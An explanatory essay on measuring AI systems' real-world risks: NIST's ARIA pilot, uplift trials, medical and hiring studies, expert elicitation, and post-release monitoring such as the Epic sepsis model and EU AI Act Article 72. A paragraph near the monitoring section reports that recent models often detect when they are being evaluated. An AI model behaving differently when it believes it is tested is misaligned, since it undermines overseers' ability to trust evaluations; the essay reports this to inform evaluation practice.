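The three tasks were harmless substitutes for situations with serious risks. In the first, testers asked about a television series without wanting to learn the ending, which stood in for private or dangerous information. In the second, they planned a meal around their dietary needs, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In the third, they planned a trip, which tested for confident falsehoods. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it could not do well by refusing everything. These tasks let NIST observe people without endangering them, but an application that withholds the ending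 of a series may still disclose medical records.

NIST combines the results in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a tree of scores from 0 to 10 in which higher means riskier. In the pilot report, NIST (2025) gives examples for three applications:

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
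| Overall (validity and reliability) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The lowest branches hold the scores for single questions, which come from annotators who read the conversations and from the testers' questionnaires. For the trip planner's field test, the annotators' scores average 3.06 and the testers' scores have a median of 1.67. The field score is the average of those two numbers, 2.36. The overall score is the highest of the three levels, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

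*Branching Out* (2025) formally defines such measurement trees. Their main advantage is that a reader can trace a score back to the answers behind it. But the overall score depends heavily on the rule for combining scores at each branch. If NIST had averaged the field testers' answers about the TV guide instead of taking the median, that application's overall score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.55.

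Two of the three applications looked riskier in field testing than in model testing, while the meal planner looked much safer. The prompts may explain the exception, because model testing used only eight for meals, and they included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Most people planning dinner probably make simpler requests. A fixed set of prompts can therefore overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use.

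Testers also rated the trip and meal planners as less risky than the annotators did. This could be because a traveller has no way of noticing that a plausible bus route is false. The annotators also had difficulty judging whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 of their 741 initial answers were "unable to determine".

These scores are best read as a demonstration of the method. They have no margins of error, and NIST cautions against comparing the applications because each had a different task. One annotation item scored 7.41 or 7.42 in all three applications' field tests, which suggests that the score depended more on the question than on the application. NIST decided only after the tests which questions measured validity and reliability, though it may do this at the design stage in future.

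Field testing comes closer to measuring the third factor than a benchmark does, because the questionnaire asks whether people would cook the meal or take the trip. But the questionnaire records only their intentions, and none of the three levels includes a group working without AI. NIST doesn't intend ARIA as a certificate, and its *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or reporting. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual on the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation, which other organisations could use for their own tests.

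### How uplift studies work

An uplift study compares how people perform with and without an AI system. Suppose the employer has 40 recruiters and randomly assigns 20 of them to use the screening system, while the other 20 work as they do now. All 40 get the same amount of time to review the same past applications, which experts have already judged. The outcome is the share of suitable applicants each recruiter would invite. If the average is 52% with the system and 45% without it, the measured uplift is 7 percentage points.

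Random assignment makes it likely that careful and careless recruiters are spread fairly evenly between the groups. The difference between the groups then comes from the system or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large the effect of chance is likely to be. If individual recruiters' results typically vary by about 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1 to 13 points. That calculation would not have been enough at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, because recruiters there chose for themselves when to consult the recommendations.

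For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 of their studies. Six of the studies concerned biology or biological risk, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to have access to the AI or not. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

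A study of that median size can miss an important effect. Suppose each of 110 people attempts one task, half of them with AI, and 40% succeed without it. The AI would have to raise the success rate by about 26 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers can detect smaller effects by giving each person several tasks or by scoring partial success. Still, a small study that finds no significant uplift is weak evidence that a system is safe.

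The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow only an internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. A new model might raise people's scores by 20 points compared with a search engine and by 2 points compared with last year's model. The 20-point figure matters to someone deciding whether to use AI at all, and the 2-point figure to someone deciding whether the new version adds risk. The hypothetical employer should compare the system with its current screening method.

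Researchers then have to choose an outcome close to the harm. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies on whether AI tools work as intended, engage users and improve outcomes. A tool can work as intended and engage users without improving outcomes. If the employer timed its recruiters but didn't record whom they invited, it could find that the system saves an hour a day but miss that the recruiters were inviting fewer suitable women.

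### What can go wrong in an uplift study

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) organises its advice around four kinds of validity from the social sciences: construct, external, internal and statistical conclusion validity. In an uplift study, internal validity means that the AI caused the measured difference. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the claimed effect. The paper adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

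The table lists some practical problems from the interviews, with remedies that the interviewees or Paskov and colleagues suggest.

| Problem | Effect on the study | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison group secretly use AI | The difference between the groups shrinks | Restricted laptops, monitoring, or a chance to confess afterwards without penalty |
| The provider changes the model during the study | Participants use different systems under one name | A guaranteed fixed version |
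| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Beginners may gain little, and chance may put more of them in one group | Training, or drawing lots separately within each skill level |
| Participants know they have AI | Their expectations may change how they work | Graders who don't know who had AI |
| The real users are too expensive or impossible to recruit | The result may not apply to them | A clear statement of which people the result covers |

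Cheating, where people in the comparison group use AI, is a bigger problem here than in a drug trial, where the comparison group probably can't get the drug. If AI adds 20 points to scores and a quarter of the comparison group uses it, the study will measure a gain of about 15. In a safety study, this underestimate makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

Changes to the model are the problem most specific to AI. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had not changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. In a three-month study, early and late participants could be using quite different systems without the researchers knowing.

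In misuse studies, researchers also can't recruit real attackers and can test only a few of the many routes to an attack. A study that finds no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Outsiders may also be unable to judge the work. The researchers behind three of the 16 studies did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons, and one interviewee complained that companies' reports often omit basics such as whether participants had a day or a week. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so studies inside the companies may have other problems.

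Common rules would make the results easier to compare. NIST released a draft of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) on 24 November 2026 and may still change it after the comment period.

### Evidence from medicine and hiring

The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues had the main features of an uplift study, including random assignment and a comparison group. It collected 600 answers from the comparison group and 600 from each of the three groups that had a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions, so the scenario writers did not write that part of the answer key.

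People using the models did worse than the models alone. They also did worse than the comparison group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The level of care showed no significant difference, but with 600 answers per group, the interval for such a difference extends nearly 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

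A medical benchmark would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a dataset based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The benchmark therefore lacked criterion validity as a predictor of users' decisions. Small differences between conversations could also matter. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

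Doctors have this problem too. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, and another in which language models improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a large benefit in a smaller trial, in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Nearly all the students had used language models before, and they had enough medical knowledge to recognise a good suggestion, which Bean and colleagues' participants may have lacked. This is only a guess, because the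 two experiments differ in so many ways, but either result alone would poorly predict how another group of users would do.

Neither of these trials involved decisions about real patients. In the Jobindex logs, which come from real use, the gap between women and men was smaller among the candidates recruiters contacted than among the system's top recommendations. A test of the software alone would have correctly found a gap but overstated its size among the candidates contacted.

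### From test scores to probabilities of harm

Often there is no human study, and someone has to decide anyway. One solution is expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates. It usually goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers describe one specific path from an output to a harm.
2. They show the experts the benchmark's tasks and the model's score.
3. Each expert privately gives a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of the probability of harm.
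4. The experts compare their reasons and may revise their estimates.
5. The organisers combine the estimates and report how far apart they are.

Suppose five experts estimate the third factor for the invented chatbot, the chance that dangerous advice leads to an injury. Their best estimates are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. With a million uses and a 0.2% rate of dangerous advice, these imply 2, 10, 20, 60 and 200 injuries. The median is 20 injuries, but the average is about 58, mostly because of the 10% estimate. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide both the experts' disagreement and the choice of how to combine their estimates.

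It helps to ask experts to estimate the probability of harm at several possible scores before anyone knows the real one. If their estimates are nearly the same for scores of 50% and 90%, the benchmark isn't very informative, and the organisation could skip it. Organisers can also include questions with known answers to find out which experts tend to be overconfident.

Elicitation makes people's assumptions explicit, which is an improvement on a vague phrase such as "low risk". But experts can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Anyone who had assumed that a high score on MedQA meant users would make good decisions would have been badly wrong, and a panel of five people who shared that assumption would have made the same mistake.

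The experts also need to know what period their estimates should cover. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that studies measure how well people use AI now, while safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it after a few years of practice. The same interviewee suggested asking specialists before a study how well its tasks represent the real world, and recording in advance what different results would imply. That would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

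### Effects that tests before release can't capture

Some effects appear only when a large part of society uses a system. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs that offer 100 interviews in total, and researchers give half of the applicants an AI tool for writing applications. The people with the tool get 60 interviews and the others get 40. The tool seems to raise a person's chances by half, from 8% to 12%, but if everyone had it, there would still be only 100 interviews. The people with the tool gained at the expense of the comparison group, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a real improvement.

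The effects of AI systems on labour markets are generally difficult to measure. A trial can show that an assistant lets one employee do the work of two, but the effect on employment also depends on prices, demand, what competitors do and which new jobs appear. NIST is also concerned about many employers relying on the same model, and the effects of that are similarly difficult to measure.

Effects on public debate are even harder to measure. Researchers can test whether one AI-written article changes its readers' minds, but they can't reproduce a whole country's media in a laboratory to see what happens when there are millions of such articles, journalists and politicians adapt to them, and readers start to doubt genuine ones. Short studies also miss slow effects. For example, recruiters who relied on a ranked list for five years might get worse at judging applications themselves, which a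 half-day experiment would not show.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by randomising larger units, such as whole offices or towns, so that people who affect one another are in the same group. Companies could also learn more from the staged releases they already carry out. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that these are an underused and fairly cheap source of evidence, provided that people's own characteristics don't determine who gets the system first. The invented employer could introduce its system in 10 of 20 branches, chosen at random, and compare the two groups for six months. For effects that these methods can't measure, organisations have to rely on monitoring after release.

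### When a human study is worth the trouble

Human studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. One of the researchers interviewed had to recruit law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another noted that reviewers may ask for a comparison with a different model, which would require finding a new group of participants. The results also become outdated quickly, as those of the medical experiment did when stronger models came out.

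Researchers also can't ethically give dangerous medical advice to sick people to find out how many follow it. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* requires a research protections office to approve tests with users before anyone enrols, and EU law requires consent for trials of unreleased high-risk systems in real conditions. Invented scenarios avoid most of the danger, but someone imagining a headache may describe it differently from someone who has one.

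Releasing a health chatbot without first studying how people use it also raises ethical problems. Its first million users run the same risks as participants in a trial, but they haven't agreed to one and no researcher is checking on them. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before such systems reach the public. That seems right for health advice, even if each study is partly out of date when it appears. Such testing would be excessive for every small update or for a tool that suggests meeting titles.

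An organisation can reasonably start with automated tests, which can rule out a bad system in an afternoon, and then watch a few people use the systems that pass. A randomised study is most worthwhile when the harm is serious, many people are exposed and the decision depends on what users do with the output. The organisation could repeat the study when a change affects what users see or how they work, and rely on automated tests for smaller updates. Relying on those tests is a compromise, because a better score doesn't guarantee that users will make better decisions.

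The hypothetical employer meets all three conditions, and its study would take little extra time. Its recruiters already have to spend about 1,700 hours labeling applications for the test set. Having 40 recruiters spend half a day on some of those applications would add 160 hours. The applications are old, so no applicant could lose an interview because of the experiment.

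## Measurement after release

The invented employer's tests cover one version of the screening system, past applicants, and recruiters new to the software, all of which will change. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes validation as "only a single snapshot in time", and the MEASURE function in NIST's framework also includes tracking after release.

### Why a valid result expires

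| Cause | Signal | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The population changes | The system selects a noticeably larger or smaller share of applicants | Label a new random sample of applications and repeat the main test |
| Users adapt | Recruiters open fewer applications from lower down the list | Repeat the study of recruiters using the system |
| The provider updates the model | Scores change on a fixed set of applications that the employer reruns every week | Repeat the full test on the new version before recruiters use it |
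| The metric becomes a target | The rewarded metric improves while a related one gets worse | Test both metrics on new applications that the provider hasn't seen |

The first signal is easy to collect because nobody has to label anything. In the larger invented test, 10% of applicants were suitable and the system selected 17% of all applicants. Suppose a simpler application form attracts many more unsuitable people, and the suitable share falls to 5%. With the same error rates, the system would select 13.5% of applicants, and its precision would fall from 47% to 30%.

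A steady selection rate is less informative, because the system would still select 15% of applicants if its sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%. The employer therefore needs scheduled tests as well as those triggered by a signal.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2020, the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Patient numbers fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, and this drop alone would have raised the share to 14%. The number of alerts also rose, by 43%. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct.

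Changes in users' behaviour are harder to interpret. Recruiters may open fewer low-ranked applications because they rarely find anyone suitable there, or because they have stopped checking the ranking. The employer could find out which by placing applications it knows to be suitable near the bottom of some practice lists. Applicants adapt too. If they learn to copy phrases from the job description, their scores may rise while recruiters invite a smaller share of the people on their list.

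Scoring the same set of applications repeatedly can reveal an unannounced model update, but not a change in the applicants. Before switching versions, the employer could have the new one score incoming applications while recruiters keep using the old version's list.

The fourth problem, often called Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. Suppose the provider earns a bonus for high precision. It could raise precision from 47% to 71% by moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one, but sensitivity would fall from 80% to 50%. Precision is a tempting target because recruiters read the selected applications and can easily count the unsuitable ones, while nobody routinely counts the suitable people the system missed.

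NIST suggests that organisations ask how often they should check a system, but leaves the interval to them. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example with a quarterly review and a new validation if the prevalence of the predicted condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. Such triggers are useful but need exact wording. If 10% of applicants are suitable, a shift of "10%" could mean a rise to 11% or to 20%. Detecting the smaller change reliably would take thousands of labelled applications.

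Recent models often detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company that supplies hospital record systems, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a new risk score every 15 minutes.

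Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the hospital measured 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance). With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709) but still raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays (6,971). Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

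The gap seems to come mainly from different definitions of sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

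So the study is poor evidence of drift, because the model may never have performed well by the hospital's definition. It is much better evidence that customers should check a developer's figures on their own data. It covered only one hospital, but later studies also found problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research into why the model's performance varied, based on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals.

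Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own patients' data, whereas the first had fixed coefficients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

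The new version is clearly better, but it still needs local testing. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert cut-off of 14 and another needed 37, so a cut-off copied from elsewhere could miss many cases or raise many false alerts. Even with locally set cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The sensitivity figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

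In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first, four years after the critical study. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after release.

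### What Article 72 requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release (the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the amended text). The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to assess whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and data. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

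Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so authorities can ask to see it. Providers of AI in many regulated products can build these duties into the monitoring they already do under product law, if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have a similar option for some uses. The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement agencies, which makes some of the most consequential systems harder to monitor.

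Article 72 doesn't specify a metric, a testing interval or a level of decline that requires action. The original version would have given providers a binding template by 2 February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. Under the amendment, the Commission must instead adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the testing duties start to apply to hiring systems.

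The hypothetical provider also depends on its customers for most of the useful data. It can log scores and software versions, but only the employer knows whom recruiters invited and whom it hired. The contract should state what data the employer will share, how often, and how applicants' personal data will be protected.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even full access to the employer's records wouldn't show whether the people it rejected were suitable. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes sensitivity much harder to monitor than precision.

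Selective labels can also hide discrimination. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who hires people from one group only if they meet a higher standard. The company then has records for fewer people from that group, but those people tend to be unusually good. If the women hired this way do better than the men, the company might conclude that its process favours women, when it has been rejecting women as good as the men it hired.

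The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of rejections. In the larger invented test, the system rejected 8,300 people, of whom 200 were suitable. Suppose recruiters review 500 of the 8,300 and find 12 suitable people, or 2.4%. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%, or between 114 and 344 suitable people among all those rejected. If the count of 800 suitable people among those selected is correct, the system's sensitivity is between 70% and 88%.

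That would reveal a collapse, but not whether the system still meets a 75% threshold. A sample of 2,000 applications with the same share of suitable people would narrow the range to about 75% to 84%. If two recruiters each spent five minutes on every application, the review would take them about 330 hours in total.

The employer should mix the sampled rejections with selected applications, so that the reviewers don't know which were rejected. It could also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where it expects more mistakes, and weight the results accordingly. But it should include some applications from the very bottom, because an error like the rule on employment gaps can put a strong applicant there. Recruiters should be able to invite any suitable people they find, so that the review would also help some applicants.

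A review still relies on recruiters' judgement, so the employer could learn more by interviewing some of the rejected applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a version of this idea with data from a large US company that knew the outcomes only for people it had interviewed. The paper compared a conventional algorithm, which picks the applicants most likely to be hired, with one that gives extra credit to applicants whose predictions are uncertain, because interviewing them provides new information.

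| | Company's recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

To estimate the hiring rates, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled many of those not interviewed. If the company had interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each interviewed applicant of that kind would count as ten. This works only if recruiters weren't choosing based on information missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants at random to stricter or more lenient screeners. Applicants selected by the strict screeners did no better than those selected by the lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners weren't detecting quality that the data missed.

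These results are encouraging, but whether an applicant "would be hired" still depends on the company's preferences. Li and colleagues had job performance ratings for only a small group of those hired. The hypothetical employer would also need to interview applicants whose prospects are uncertain, and an employer with few vacancies may not want to use interviews to gather information.

In hospitals, a successful alert can prevent the outcome it predicted, which lowers the system's measured precision. Suppose a system flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, so its precision is 50%. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of those illnesses, only 40 patients will become ill and the measured precision will be 20%. A hospital that relied on this figure could abandon an effective system.

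Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many cases treatment prevented and adding them back, which gives (40 + 60) / 200 = 50%. The method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. Hospitals can do without that estimate by hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients, though this could deprive some of them of care they need.

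The bias can also go the other way. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture test. An alert could prompt those orders and so appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

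Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that there were too many sepsis alerts during the first weeks of COVID-19, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. A count published in 2021 showed how much alerts had increased at 24 hospitals.

Complaints about an AI system are poor evidence of how common a problem is. Suppose employer A receives 40 justified complaints about wrongful rejection and employer B receives 10, each from 10,000 applicants. If 20% of wrongly rejected people complain to A but only 2% complain to B, A has wrongly rejected 200 people and B has wrongly rejected 500.

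Appeals have the same weakness. If the employer reverses 20 of 50 appealed rejections, that doesn't mean 40% of all its rejections were wrong, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, describes similar problems with incident reports, including underreporting and missing data on how many people used the device. It notes that experts use such reports mainly to spot trends and suggest hypotheses, rather than to confirm that a device is safe.

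By investigating a report, the employer can often work out what share of applicants the problem affected. Suppose three applicants complain that the system ignored the second page of their CVs. The provider reproduces the fault and finds that it affects one file format. Of the 10,000 applicants in the logs, 600 used that format, so the fault affected 6% of applicants. Recruiters can then review those 600 applications again. The provider should also warn its other customers, whose applicants may not have noticed anything wrong.
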